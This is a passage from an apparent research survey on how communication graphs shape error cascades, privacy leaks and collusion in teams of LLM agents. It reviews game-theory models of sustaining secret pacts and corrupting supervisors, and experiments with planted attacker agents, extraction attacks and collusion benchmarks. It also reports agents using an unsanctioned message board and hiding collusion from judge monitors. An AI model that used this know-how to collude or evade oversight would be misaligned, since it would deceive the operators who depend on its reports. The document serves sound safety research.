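These models fit LLM agents only in part. A human conspirator who is caught may name only direct contacts, but one agent's log can contain forwarded text from members several edges away. Copies of one LLM also share whatever disposition led one of them to collude. Finding one colluder is therefore a reason to check every copy, including those it never contacted, so a sparse graph protects the group less than the formula suggests. The forecast also assumes that the coalition is trying to hide. The OpenAI agents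 that used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 had nearly all-to-all contact, which the game theory model predicts when detection is unlikely, but convenience would explain it equally well.

### When cheating on the pact pays

A coalition also has to deter its own members from cheating. No court will enforce a secret agreement, so members usually threaten to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. They can carry out that threat only after they learn of the cheating.

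Suppose the pact pays each auditor 1 a round. A cheater gets 2 a round until all the others know, and from then on everyone gets 0. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value of a payoff one round from now relative to the same payoff today. It can also stand for the probability that there will be another round. If the news takes *d* rounds to reach everyone, the two choices are worth

- keeping to the pact: 1 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 1/(1 − *δ*)
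- cheating: 2(1 + *δ* + … + *δ*^(*d*−1)) = 2(1 − *δ*^*d*)/(1 − *δ*).

Keeping to the pact is at least as good as breaking it when *δ*^*d* ≥ 0.5, where *δ* is the discount factor. If news crosses one edge per round, *d* is the graph's diameter, the largest number of edges on a shortest path between any two agents.

| Graph (nine agents) | *d* | Lowest *δ* that sustains the pact | Expected number of rounds at that *δ* | Lowest *δ* if each member stops on hearing the news |
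|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Star | 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 | 0.69 |
| Hierarchy | 4 | 0.84 | 6.3 | 0.77 |
| Ring | 4 | 0.84 | 6.3 | 0.74 |
| Chain | 8 | 0.92 | 12.0 | 0.84 |

The main simplification is that the cheater collects the full 2 until the last member hears, although in practice the members who hear first would stop first. The last column instead assumes that each of the eight others supplies an eighth of the cheater's 2 and stops as soon as the news arrives. The pact then holds if, for the member with the most to gain from cheating, the average of *δ*^(distance) to the other eight is at least 0.5. The thresholds fall, but the complete graph still sustains a pact most easily and the chain least easily.

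Wolitzky (2012), in *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, proves a much more general version. In every round, each player chooses how much to contribute, at a cost to itself, and sees only what its neighbours do. A player who sees a neighbour contribute too little stops contributing forever, a strategy known as a grim trigger. That player's own neighbours notice and stop in turn, so the news travels without anybody sending a message. Wolitzky shows that on a fixed network no other strategy sustains more cooperation. If everyone benefits from everyone's contributions, the most that player *i* can be induced to contribute is

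*x*ᵢ = sum over all other players *j* of *δ*^(distance from *i* to *j*) × *f*(*x*ⱼ),

where *f*(*x*ⱼ) is the benefit that others get from *j*'s contribution. The sum is what player *i* would lose by cheating, with distant players counting for less because they react later.

With *δ* = 0.5 and *f*(*x*) = √*x*, each of nine players can contribute 16 in a complete graph but only 3.5 in a ring. In a star, the hub can contribute 9.6 and each outer player 5.7. The hub can contribute more because all eight others would see it cheat at once. Wolitzky also proves that adding an edge never lowers what any player can contribute.

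The same sum applies to honest cooperation. If the auditors have agreed to recheck one another's work, *x*ᵢ is the effort auditor *i* puts into rechecking. If they have agreed to approve everything unread, *x*ᵢ is the risk auditor *i* takes for the others. Adding edges therefore strengthens both kinds of agreement, and removing edges weakens both.

The graph can matter less in some settings. Nava surveys games in which players see only their neighbours, and notes that network structure is usually irrelevant to enforcing cooperation under some conditions on the frequency of play. The table shows why this can happen, since all five graphs sustain the pact at *δ* = 0.95. Wolitzky also assumes that players never see the overall result of their choices. If the company instead publishes the number of false invoices caught each week, colluders may infer from this that someone has defected, whatever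 the graph.

Wolitzky finds that larger groups typically sustain more cooperation when every member gets the full benefit of a contribution, while smaller groups sustain more when members must divide the benefit. An agreement to share a trick for passing an automated check could therefore grow more easily than an agreement to split a fixed computing budget.

Members may also want to change the graph. Wolitzky shows that a player who benefits only from its neighbours never gains by cutting a link, and that only the complete graph is stable if players can also add links. A player who benefits from everyone may gain by cutting a link, since it can then contribute less without being seen. Colluders who exchange favours should therefore add channels, while those who share a common gain may drop some. Wolitzky (2014) later corrected the proof of the main theorem, which needs a further condition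 when some players don't benefit from others. The condition is that if one player benefits from another's contributions, everyone on a shortest path between them must benefit too. A pact between two outer auditors in a star with an honest hub would not meet this condition.

For LLM agents, memory is probably the biggest difference. An agent that starts each task with an empty context cannot punish earlier betrayals it does not remember, and one that will be shut down after the task has no later rounds to lose. Both conditions should make it harder to sustain a pact that rests on threats. The length of a round also matters. If agents can exchange ten messages before the next batch of invoices arrives, news can cross even the nine-agent chain in time, and *d* is 1 in every connected graph. A shared message board has the same effect.

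Grim triggers are also fragile. Wolitzky points out that one instance of shirking eventually destroys all cooperation, and LLM agents make mistakes. If an auditor in the pact accidentally checked one batch properly, the pact could collapse. A coalition that forgives mistakes would last longer, but deliberate cheaters would also go unpunished for longer.

The threshold for *δ* may not apply when the agents are copies of one another. If an agent assumes its copies will always choose as it does, it compares only two outcomes, everyone colluding and everyone cheating, and has no reason to cheat even in a single round. Agents may also keep to a pact because of an instruction or a habit from training, without weighing payoffs. LLM agents playing rival firms divided up a market without being told to, so payoffs in a prompt can influence behaviour. But this doesn't show that the agents discount future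 rounds as the theory assumes.

### When agents copy successful neighbours

More edges have the opposite effect in a well-known model from biology. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) models players with no memory on a graph. A cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit *b*, at a cost *c* to itself per neighbour. A defector gives nothing and has no cost. In each step, a random player dies and a copy of one of its neighbours takes its place, with each neighbour's chance proportional to its success. In a cultural version, the player abandons its strategy and copies a neighbour's.

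On graphs where every player has *k* neighbours, natural selection favours cooperation if

*b*/*c* > *k*.

Favoring cooperation here means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a player with no advantage or disadvantage. The rule assumes that the game only slightly affects success and that the population is much larger than *k*.

This is because copying creates clusters of cooperators. When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours, because cooperators tend to descend from or imitate one another. That extra cooperator raises its payoff by *b*, while helping all *k* of its neighbours lowers its payoff by *ck*, so it does better than the defector when *b* exceeds *ck*. Having more neighbours increases the loss but not the gain.

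Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule in simulations of 100 and 500 players, with 2 to 10 neighbours each. The fit was good, but passing the threshold was not always enough, especially in the smaller population and on irregular graphs with many edges. For *N* players in equivalent positions, each with *k* neighbours, the exact condition is

*b*/*c* > *k*(*N* − 2)/(*N* − 2*k*), provided *N* is larger than 2*k*.

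With 100 players and four neighbours each, selection favours cooperation only if the benefit is more than 4.3 times the cost, which is close to the simple rule. In a team of nine, the threshold is 2.8 on a ring with two neighbours each and 28 on a ring with four. In the complete graph, selection never favours cooperation. The gap from the simple rule is large in a small team because a cooperator helps a large share of the players it competes with. The rule was derived for large populations, so it is a poor guide to most agent teams.

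The result also depends heavily on how players update their strategies. If a randomly chosen player keeps its own strategy or imitates a neighbour, with probabilities proportional to success, Ohtsuki and colleagues find that the threshold rises to *k* + 2. If players are instead chosen to reproduce in proportion to their success, and each copy replaces a random neighbour, selection always favours defection. In that case, the cooperator and the defector at the edge of a cluster compete directly. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help, and the cooperator does worse because giving help reduces its own payoff.

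The biological model's result conflicts with Wolitzky's because only Wolitzky's players can remember who cheated and punish them. Edges help his players notice cheating. In the biological model, each edge adds a neighbour to help, which lowers the player's own payoff. An LLM team whose agents track who has kept a promise is closer to Wolitzky's model.

The biological model would fit a system that replaces its agents' instructions over time. Suppose the invoice company scores its auditors each week, picks one at random, and replaces its prompt with a successful neighbour's. If approving a neighbour's invoices unread lowers an auditor's own score a little and raises the neighbour's a lot, the habit could spread around a ring. If the company instead copies the best auditor's prompt to a random neighbour, the model predicts that the habit will die out, as would honest help that lowers the helper's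 score. But most teams have no such process while they work, and agents with identical weights and prompts start with little variation to select from.

### A supervisor that joins the pact

In a hierarchy, an overseer usually relies on managers to report what workers do. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) examines what happens when managers and workers can make secret deals. In its model, an agent works for a principal, who owns the result but cannot see the agent's effort. A supervisor sees some evidence of that effort and reports to the principal.

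If all payments are visible, the principal can easily solve the problem by paying the supervisor a fixed wage and basing the agent's pay on the supervisor's report. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, so the principal knows as much as the supervisor does, and the only cost is the supervisor's wage.

Hidden payments can make an inspector useless. In Tirole's example, a principal hires a worker to make parts and an engineer to test a sample of them. The engineer can always report fewer faulty parts than the sample contained. A bad report lowers the total that the principal pays the two of them, so they do better by agreeing on a good report and sharing the difference. The principal then learns nothing from the report and might as well not hire the engineer.

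The same happens in the nine-agent hierarchy if a worker would lose a bonus of 10 for skipping its checks. The worker would pay its manager any amount below 10 to stay silent, and a manager on a fixed wage gains from any such offer. The company can outbid the worker by paying the manager 10 for each confirmed report, but that makes supervision expensive. If the manager can invent evidence, the payment also gives it a reason to accuse honest workers.

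Tirole expects organisations to respond with weaker incentives, impersonal rules and shorter working relationships, since people who work together for years can more easily repay favours. This could explain why organisations use outside auditors and move civil servants between posts. Supervision can still work if the principal sees a result that depends on the true quality of the work, because the principal can then tie the supervisor's pay to that result as well. Secret deals also cause no loss in the special case where this result is money and the supervisor does not mind risk, because the supervisor can then take on all the profit and loss and has no reason to cover for the agent.

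Later economists disagreed about how costly such collusion is and how to prevent it. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, finds in a similar three-level model that collusion adds no cost for the principal if the supervisor reports "hard" information, meaning evidence that others can verify. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add deals made earlier, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor. They show that the principal can ignore these deals if monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost. *Preventing Collusion through Discretion* (2011) argues against strict rules, claiming that middle managers with more freedom to decide are less likely to collude with workers.

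LLM agents rarely receive wages, but Tirole expects most hidden transfers to be non-monetary. A manager agent could give a worker easier batches, and the worker could praise the manager in its own reports to the top agent. If the company resets both agents' contexts or changes the pairings between tasks, neither can count on the other to return a favour. Outbidding the worker by offering the manager a larger reward is less promising. A bonus described in a prompt works only if the model treats it as a goal, and rewards during training could teach a manager to produce reports that only look like discoveries.

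The problem is harder when the manager and worker are copies of the same model. The manager may approve a bad shortcut because it would have taken the same one. Without a hidden transfer, the company has nothing to outbid or interrupt, and it would need a manager built on a different model or some other independent check. Kessler's point about hard information seems to carry over best to LLM agents. Ordinary code can record which invoices a worker opened and send that record straight to the overseer, so the manager can't alter or withhold it.

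## Experiments on how errors and false claims spread through agent teams

Researchers usually study error cascades by deliberately making one agent in a team wrong and checking how far the others follow it. The star graph was the safest in one experiment and the most dangerous in another, and so was the chain. The experiments differed in which agent held the error, whose answer counted as the team's, and whether the other agents could have done the task themselves, and these differences explain most of the apparent conflict.

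### Thinning out a complete graph

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest test of link density. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. They answered in a fixed order, and each read the answers of the earlier agents linked to it. Shen and colleagues began with every possible link and removed links at random until only a chain remained.

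For each graph, they took 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, instructed one agent to give a wrong answer, and checked whether the team's final answer became wrong too. A graph's score is the average, over all six agents, of

(1 if the final answer flips, 0 if it does not) / √(number of the agent's neighbours).

The score was highest in the complete graph and up to 19% lower in the chain. They then ran the reverse test, giving one agent the correct answer to each of 500 questions the team had got wrong. The chain again scored lowest, and the complete graph scored 10.5% higher.

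The raw difference between the graphs is larger than these percentages suggest, because the formula divides by a larger number in a complete graph, where each agent has five neighbours. If all six agents are equally influential, undoing the division implies that a planted error flipped the final answer about 2.2 times as often in the complete graph as in the chain, and a planted correct answer about twice as often. Extra edges therefore strengthened errors and corrections by similar amounts.

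The teams were most accurate at intermediate density. Shen and colleagues explain that a moderately sparse graph blocks many errors while still letting good answers through. Ideally, reliable agents would have many edges and error-prone agents few, but the designer would need to know which agents are reliable. Shen and colleagues trained a program to estimate this for each question. Two existing automatic edge-pruning methods balanced errors and corrections no better than random graphs of moderate density. The best density presumably also depends on how often the agents are right, so it would probably be different for a much better model than GPT-3.5.

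### Is the star safe?

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a star graph was more resilient to a faulty agent than a complete graph (*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*). They gave four GPT-3.5 agents arithmetic questions with hidden traps and made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its role so that it made inconspicuous mistakes or by intercepting its messages and inserting errors.

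| Graph (four agents) | No fault | Rewritten role | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 36.0% | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| Complete graph | 28.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |

The test had only 50 questions, so 36% is 18 correct answers. The rewritten role reduced the star's correct answers by three and the complete graph's by four. The altered messages reduced them by four and six, respectively. These differences of one or two answers are very weak evidence that the star is safer.

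Their main experiment, on six existing agent systems and four kinds of task, gives somewhat better support. When one agent was faulty, systems with an agent above the others lost 5.5 points on average, while "flat" systems of equals lost 10.5. But the systems also differ in roles and prompts, and one flat system has only two agents, so the shape of the graph may not explain the gap.

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. Six GPT-4o-mini agents judged whether factual statements were true, then revised their answers over ten rounds after reading their neighbours' answers. One agent, the attacker, defended a wrong answer throughout and argued against any agent that disagreed. In the graph that the paper calls a star, the average accuracy of the other five agents fell from 95.0% to 66.8%, the worst result of the five graphs.

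That graph was almost certainly not a plain star. Yu, Wang and colleagues report an efficiency (the average of 1/distance over all pairs of agents) of 0.833. A plain star of six agents has an efficiency of 0.667, and adding a ring that joins the five outer agents raises it to exactly 0.833. The centrality they report for the attacker also matches that of the hub in the graph with the ring. The same kind of check indicates that the attacker was at the end of the chain and at the top of the tree.

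| Graph (six agents) | Edges | Attacker's position | Share of messages from the attacker | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | End | 10% | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| Complete graph | 15 | Any | 20% | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| Ring | 6 | Any | 20% | 93.9% | 78.2% |
| Tree | 5 | Top | 17% | 93.9% | 75.0% |
| Star with outer ring | 10 | Hub | 33% | 95.0% | 66.8% |

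The fourth column shows the share of an honest agent's incoming messages that came from the attacker, averaged over the five honest agents. This share tracks the drop in accuracy better than the number of edges does. In the complete graph the attacker also reached everyone directly, but each honest agent heard from the other four honest agents too, and accuracy fell only half as far as in the star with an outer ring. Accuracy in the tree fell further than the attacker's share of messages would predict, perhaps because the agents at the bottom hear from only one neighbour and cannot check what it tells them.

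In a plain star of six agents, the same share would be 100% with the attacker at the hub and 4% with the attacker anywhere else. Both figures are more extreme than any in the table. Huang and colleagues credit their star's leader with limiting the damage, which makes sense only if the fault was in a worker. Their experiment therefore placed the fault where a star spreads it least, while the other experiment placed it at the hub, where it spreads most.

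Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, offer a model that separates the relevant factors. It approximates the effect of a planted error as

change in the final answer = *C* × *T* × *B* × size of the planted error.

The matrix *B* describes which agents receive the error, *T* describes how it spreads through the graph and the agents' responses, and *C* describes whose output counts as the final answer.

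Suppose the nine invoice auditors form a star in which the hub averages the exchange rates that the eight others report, and everyone then adopts the hub's figure. If one outer auditor's rate is too high by 8 cents, the team's rate ends up 1 cent too high. If the hub makes the same mistake after averaging, the team's rate is too high by the full 8 cents. When all nine are equally likely to make the mistake, the hub accounts for half of the expected error. A hub could prevent an outer auditor's error from spreading by spotting the odd figure and discarding it.

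The two experiments also differed in *C*. Huang and colleagues scored the team's final output, while *NetSafe* averaged the accuracy of the individual honest agents. If the company uses only the hub's report, an outer auditor left with a false figure does no harm, but it would still lower the *NetSafe* score.

Huang and colleagues also found that the harm depended on the faulty agent's position in the team. In the two-agent system Camel, the code-writing score was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was. In MetaGPT, a faulty product manager lowered the score to 22.0 and a faulty engineer to 26.8. In a third system, AgentVerse, they used the rewritten roles to make two agents faulty at once. The team answered 14% of the arithmetic questions correctly with a faulty solver and critic, and 2%, or one question out of 50, with a faulty solver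 and planner.

*From Spark to Fire* tracked a single false claim through teams of several shapes. By the end, the claim had reached every agent in the star, 98% of agents in the mesh, 92% in a layered team and 82% in a layered team with sideways links. The mesh had more edges than the star, but the fitted chance that an edge passes the claim on in one round was 0.37 in the mesh, compared with 0.67 in the star. This fits the idea that messages from other agents dilute a false one. It also counts against the assumption in Niu and colleagues' main model that every added edge adds the same exposure. Agents that had adopted the claim rarely dropped it, with fitted recovery rates of at most 2.5% per round.

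A star graph therefore protects a team fairly well against a faulty outer agent but poorly against a faulty hub. If all the agents run on the same model, there is no particular reason to expect the hub to be more reliable than the others.

### When the chain is the worst graph

The chain resisted planted errors best in the experiments by Shen and colleagues and, on factual statements, in *NetSafe*. But Huang and colleagues found that "linear" systems, in which work passes one way along a line of agents, lost the most, 23.7 points on average. With GPT-4o and a rewritten role, the average score fell from 67.2 to 30.1 for linear systems and from 67.8 to 60.8 for hierarchical ones. Parks and Alharthi also found that a one-way chain accumulated the most error of their three graphs. Its error rose steadily from step to step, while the curves for the star and the mesh were flatter.

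These results are compatible because the experiments gave agents different jobs. Where the chain did well, every agent answered the same question. An agent that received a wrong answer could compare it with its own, and a false claim could spread only if one agent after another accepted it. In the linear systems, one agent wrote a program and later agents reviewed or tested it. If the programmer was faulty, the other agents had no independent version to compare its program with.

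Most real chains resemble the second case, because developers usually build them to divide a job into stages. The advice to prefer sparse graphs could therefore mislead a developer whose agents depend on each other's output.

Extra checks can repair much of the damage without changing the order of the stages. Huang and colleagues told the agents in a three-agent coding pipeline to challenge what they received, and added an inspector that read and corrected every message. With a faulty programmer, the pipeline's score rose from 43.3 to 75.0, close to the 76.2 it reached with no faulty agent. But such checks depend on the reviewer's ability to spot errors. In one example, the agents noticed a bug in a piece of code but accepted the same code once it included a comment that the bug had been corrected.

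### Leaks of private details

In their memory-leakage study (Findings of ACL 2026), Liu and colleagues measured how facts spread rather than errors. The study is useful here because they varied the positions of both the agent holding the private details and the attacker trying to extract them. The attacker asked for the details as if the team's task required them, and the researchers counted how many appeared in the attacker's final message.

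The table shows the results for six agents running Llama-3.1-70B. The last column shows the averages recalculated so that every choice of attacker and target is equally likely.

| Graph (six agents) | Details leaked, as published | Details leaked, all pairs equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Star with outer ring | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| Star | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Ring | 17.0% | 19.2% |
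| Tree | 15.1% | Not calculated |
| Chain | 13.0% | 13.0% |

The recalculation matters most for the star. The published average gives equal weight to three cases: the target is the hub (30.8% leakage), the attacker is the hub (26.0%), or neither is (12.8%). But if the two positions are chosen at random, neither agent is the hub two thirds of the time. With that weighting, the star leaks about as much as the ring, rather than clearly more as in the published average. The tree has no recalculated figure because Liu and colleagues tested only a third of its possible attacker-target pairs.

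Leakage fell sharply with distance. In the ring, 29.5% of details leaked to a direct neighbour, 15.4% to an agent two edges away and 6.1% to the agent opposite. In the chain, only 1.3% leaked from one end to the other. Adding an outer ring to the star raised leakage between adjacent outer agents from 12.8% to 25.3%, because their messages no longer had to pass through the hub.

Small differences in these figures probably mean little, because Liu and colleagues got results from 22.4% to 27.6% for three placements in a complete graph, where all positions are equivalent. The gap between the complete graph and the chain is much larger than that 5.2-point spread, but the gap between the star and the ring is not.

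Changing the model mattered more than changing the graph. In the complete graph, GPT-4o leaked 4.5% of details and Llama-3.1-70B leaked 25.3%. Moving Llama from the complete graph to the chain only about halved its leakage. The ranking of graphs was much less clear for the GPT-4o models. With six agents running GPT-4o-mini, the tree leaked the most, at 5.3%. Dates and places leaked most often, and regulated identifiers such as social security numbers hardly ever leaked, which suggests that the models' safety training blocked details that would otherwise have spread through the graph.

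Most leaks happened in the first two or three rounds. An overseer who reviews the conversation only after it ends will usually be too late to stop them.

### Errors that nobody planted

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied the mistakes that teams make on their own. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks that included financial analysis, web research and software repair. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with similar computing budgets. In "independent" teams, the agents never saw each other's work and their outputs were simply joined together. "Centralised" teams were stars, "decentralised" teams were complete graphs, and "hybrid" teams were stars with some links between the outer agents.

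The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These factors are estimates, based on the tokens in each run's record, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not counts of wrong answers. Average success rates differ much less.

| Team | Published amplification factor | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
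|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The last column is calculated from the success rates. For independent teams, it is 63.0/53.4, or 1.18. Kim and colleagues estimate that failed tasks are amplified by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. They also found that the published factor did not significantly predict success once they controlled for other features of the team. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 do not measure the risk of a wrong result.

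The independent teams failed most often, even though their agents had no edges between them and so could not spread errors to one another. Their mistakes went straight into the final output because no other agent had a chance to catch them. In an epidemic model, by contrast, a team with no edges would be the safest possible.

Stars and complete graphs had almost the same success rate, though their mistakes differed a little. The share of cases in which agents failed to use an earlier fact they needed was 8.3% in the star, 11.2% in the complete graph and 24.1% in independent teams. Hybrid teams, which add links between the outer agents of a star, had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% in the star. The added links may therefore introduce new mistakes as well as new checks.

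The task affected success far more than the choice between these graphs did. The star graph raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1%, because several agents could research different parts of a question at once. On a planning task, it cut success from 56.8% to 28.2%, because each step depended on the one before.

Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models within a star. On web research, strong workers under a weak hub did better than weak workers under a strong hub. A weak hub can still pass on good work, whereas a hub that keeps asserting something false misleads everyone, so this result can be consistent with the evidence that faults at the hub do the most harm.

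### What carries over to current teams

All the experiments with planted faults used small teams, in which the graphs hardly differ. A ring of four agents lacks only two of the six edges in a complete graph, and in a ring of six, no two agents are more than three edges apart. Differences in the epidemic threshold also grow with team size, so these experiments probably understate how much the graph matters in a team of hundreds. Adding honest agents did not reliably improve accuracy. When *NetSafe* increased the number of honest agents in its star graph from seven to nine, accuracy on factual statements fell from 74.9% to 71.1%.

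A more serious limitation of question-answering tasks is that every agent can usually check the claim for itself. In *NetSafe*, misinformation reduced accuracy by an average of 18.2% for factual statements but only 3.2% for mathematics problems, which the agents could work through again. For mathematics, final accuracy was highest in the complete graph and lowest in the tree, with a difference of less than three points.

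One conversation shows how the factual errors spread. The agents were judging whether it is true that, according to the first law of thermodynamics, energy cannot be created or destroyed. The attacker argued that the statement was misleading because it did not mention that energy changes form. An honest agent that had first answered "true" called this argument reasonable in the fourth round, switched to "false", and still held that answer in the tenth. The attacker had given a bad reason for rejecting a true statement without making any false claim about energy itself.

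In most office work, agents depend on information that their colleagues cannot see. Each of the nine auditors has its own batch of invoices, so the others cannot recalculate a total it reports. A false figure should spread more easily in such a team than a wrong answer to an exam question.

Some content hardly spread in any graph. When the attacker in *NetSafe* promoted stereotypes instead of factual errors, the honest agents rejected them at least 99.6% of the time in all five graphs. In a separate test, a single GPT-3.5 agent surrounded by five agents that produced harmful text produced almost none itself. Both results fit the leakage study, where the models' training had more effect than the graph.

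Current models are still vulnerable to false claims. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, confident liars misled GPT-5.6-sol agents that had solved every problem before the discussion. The team's rule gave more weight to agents that claimed more confidence, so the result is better evidence about the rule than about the graph. But it does show that an agent able to solve a problem can still abandon the right answer.

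The newest of these studies, by Yu, Lu and colleagues, appeared in November 2026. They tested three Qwen models, the largest being Qwen3.5-122B, in six arrangements that included a hierarchy, a sequence and a mesh. They ran each task with and without a planted error and measured how each agent's output changed in response to its input. They then combined these measurements along the graph to predict how strongly the whole team would react. The predicted and measured rankings had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the team's reaction directly.

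The method also identifies the agent whose work has deteriorated more than its inputs can explain. Giving that agent retrieved evidence raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. That gain is larger than most of the differences between graphs in this section, so a developer with a working team may improve it more by finding and supporting its weakest agent than by changing its communication graph.

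None of these studies directly settles the dispute about the star. To settle it, researchers would need to test a plain star and a complete graph of agents running a current frontier model, with the same fault placed first in the hub and then in an outer agent. They would also need to score both the final output and each agent's own answer, and to use far more than 50 questions.

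## Experiments on collusion between LLM agents

Collusion requires at least two agents to coordinate, whereas a single faulty agent can start an error cascade. To detect collusion, a researcher has to compare what the agents did with what they would have done without the coalition. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura and colleagues make this comparison in teams that are supposed to cooperate. Other researchers study how agents coordinate when they are given a malicious goal from the start or compete as sellers.

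### Tasks with a known best outcome

Nakamura and colleagues use three tasks in which every combination of the agents' choices has a score. In the software task, each agent represents an engineer and claims at most one ticket (a small piece of work). The team gains points for each ticket claimed, with more for urgent ones, and loses points when an agent lacks the right skills or time or when two agents claim the same ticket. In the hospital task, departments schedule patients while a "resource provisioner" moves supplies between hospitals. In the third task, agents schedule meetings. The agents talk for several rounds and then make their choices.

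The highest possible score comes either from trying every combination or from the way the researchers built the task. **Overall regret** is the gap between that score and the team's actual score. An individual agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. From these individual figures, Nakamura and colleagues calculate

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition.

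Suppose two of the nine auditors collude. If each of them could have earned 1 more point by choosing differently, and the other seven could have earned 4 more on average, the coalition advantage is 3.

This measure can detect a coalition that profits at its teammates' expense without lowering the team's total score. But it can miss harm when colluders take the best tickets and double claims lose points, because the victims may have no better choice left and therefore little regret.

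The judge model, GPT-5.4, reads the agents' messages and gives scores from 0 to 5, averaged over three prompts. Three people also rated 36 of the conversations. The judge's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.67 on the simplest prompt and at about 0.4 on the two that asked about manipulation. The judge agreed with the human consensus about as well as a single human rater did, though 36 conversations are too few to rule out a real difference.

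### Collusion in words and in deeds

Using both measures, Nakamura and colleagues distinguish three kinds of collusion:

- In direct collusion, agents plan to favour themselves in their messages and also do so in their choices.
- In attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper", they make the plan but their choices don't carry it out.
- In hidden collusion, their choices favour the coalition although their messages look innocent.

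Two agents running the model Kimi-K2 planned together in the software task but gained little, an example of collusion on paper. Letting them choose first hardly helped, so they had apparently overlooked better tickets that were still free. Simply instructing them to maximise the coalition's joint reward raised its advantage more than prompts that encouraged deception and manipulation.

Messages were also a poor guide to behavior when Nakamura and colleagues compared 19 models. The models whose messages became more suspicious after two agents received a private channel were not the ones whose coalitions gained most. The correlation was −0.24 without an instruction to collude and −0.14 with one, and neither differs reliably from zero. An overseer who reads only the messages could therefore flag a harmless pair and miss a successful one. However, a gain with innocent messages isn't necessarily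 hidden collusion, since it could also come from luck or from two agents coordinating well.

### A private channel between two honest agents

The 19-model comparison tested whether a private channel is enough to make honest agents collude. In the control runs, all agents talked on one public channel. In the test runs, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel. Their prompts did not mention collusion and described the private channel the same way as the public one. In a third set of runs, the prompts told the pair to act as a secret coalition and maximise its joint reward. Each model faced the same ten scenarios with and without the private channel.

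| Change from the control runs | Not told to collude | Told to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models (57.89%) | 15 of 19 models (78.95%) |
| Judge score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models (10.53%) | 15 of 19 models (78.95%) |

If the private channel had no effect on the agents' choices, each model would have about an even chance of showing a rise. At least 11 of the 19 models would then show one 32% of the time, so a count of 11 is no evidence of collusion in the agents' actions. At least 15 would show one only 1% of the time, so the instruction to collude probably had an effect.

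The paper's own statistical tests support this. Without an instruction to collude, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 0.31 on average (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19) and the judge score by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). Nakamura and colleagues conclude that unprompted collusion appears mainly in communication. That is much weaker than the claim in their abstract that most models show a propensity to collude.

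They then ran only GPT-4.1-mini on 50 scenarios, because its coalition advantage had risen a lot in the first test. The private channel raised that advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30), a result they describe as exploratory. Larger models generally colluded less in their choices than smaller ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 colluded little in any of the three tasks, even when told to.

Even the rise in the judge score may not show collusion in the ordinary sense. In a sample message from an uninstructed pair, one agent tells the other which task it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which a team would want any two members to do. In a sample from an instructed pair, by contrast, one agent proposes to keep nudging the others toward the heavy work. The judge's scale gives 2 points for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so two agents dividing up tasks in private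 could easily raise the score by half a point.

The test also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra capacity, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. The private channel lets two agents hide messages, but also exchange more of them than anyone else, so they might gain an advantage simply because they coordinate better. A fairer control would give the pair a second channel that everybody can read. If coalition advantage rose just as much with that channel, secrecy would not be the cause.

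The same problem affects a comparison that added the private channel to several different graphs. The complete graph had lower regret than the others, and its agents were less prone to collude without prompting. One explanation is that the well-connected majority could protect itself. But in a sparse graph, the private channel may join two agents that had no direct contact before, so it adds more capacity there than in a complete graph.

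### Lies and persuasion on different graphs

A coalition can also work by misleading its teammates. In the meeting task, Nakamura and colleagues had several agents repeat the same false claim, for example that a particular colleague was away all week. The teams ran GPT-4.1-mini on six kinds of graph. Three were the complete graph, the chain and the star, and the other three were random:

- In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every pair of agents has the same chance of an edge.
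- A Watts–Strogatz graph starts as a ring in which agents know their near neighbours, and then has some of its edges rewired at random.
- A Barabási–Albert graph grows by linking new agents mostly to well-connected ones, which creates hubs.

In most of these graphs, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars. The team's joint reward changed less, probably because a false belief about one colleague disrupts only the meetings that colleague should attend.

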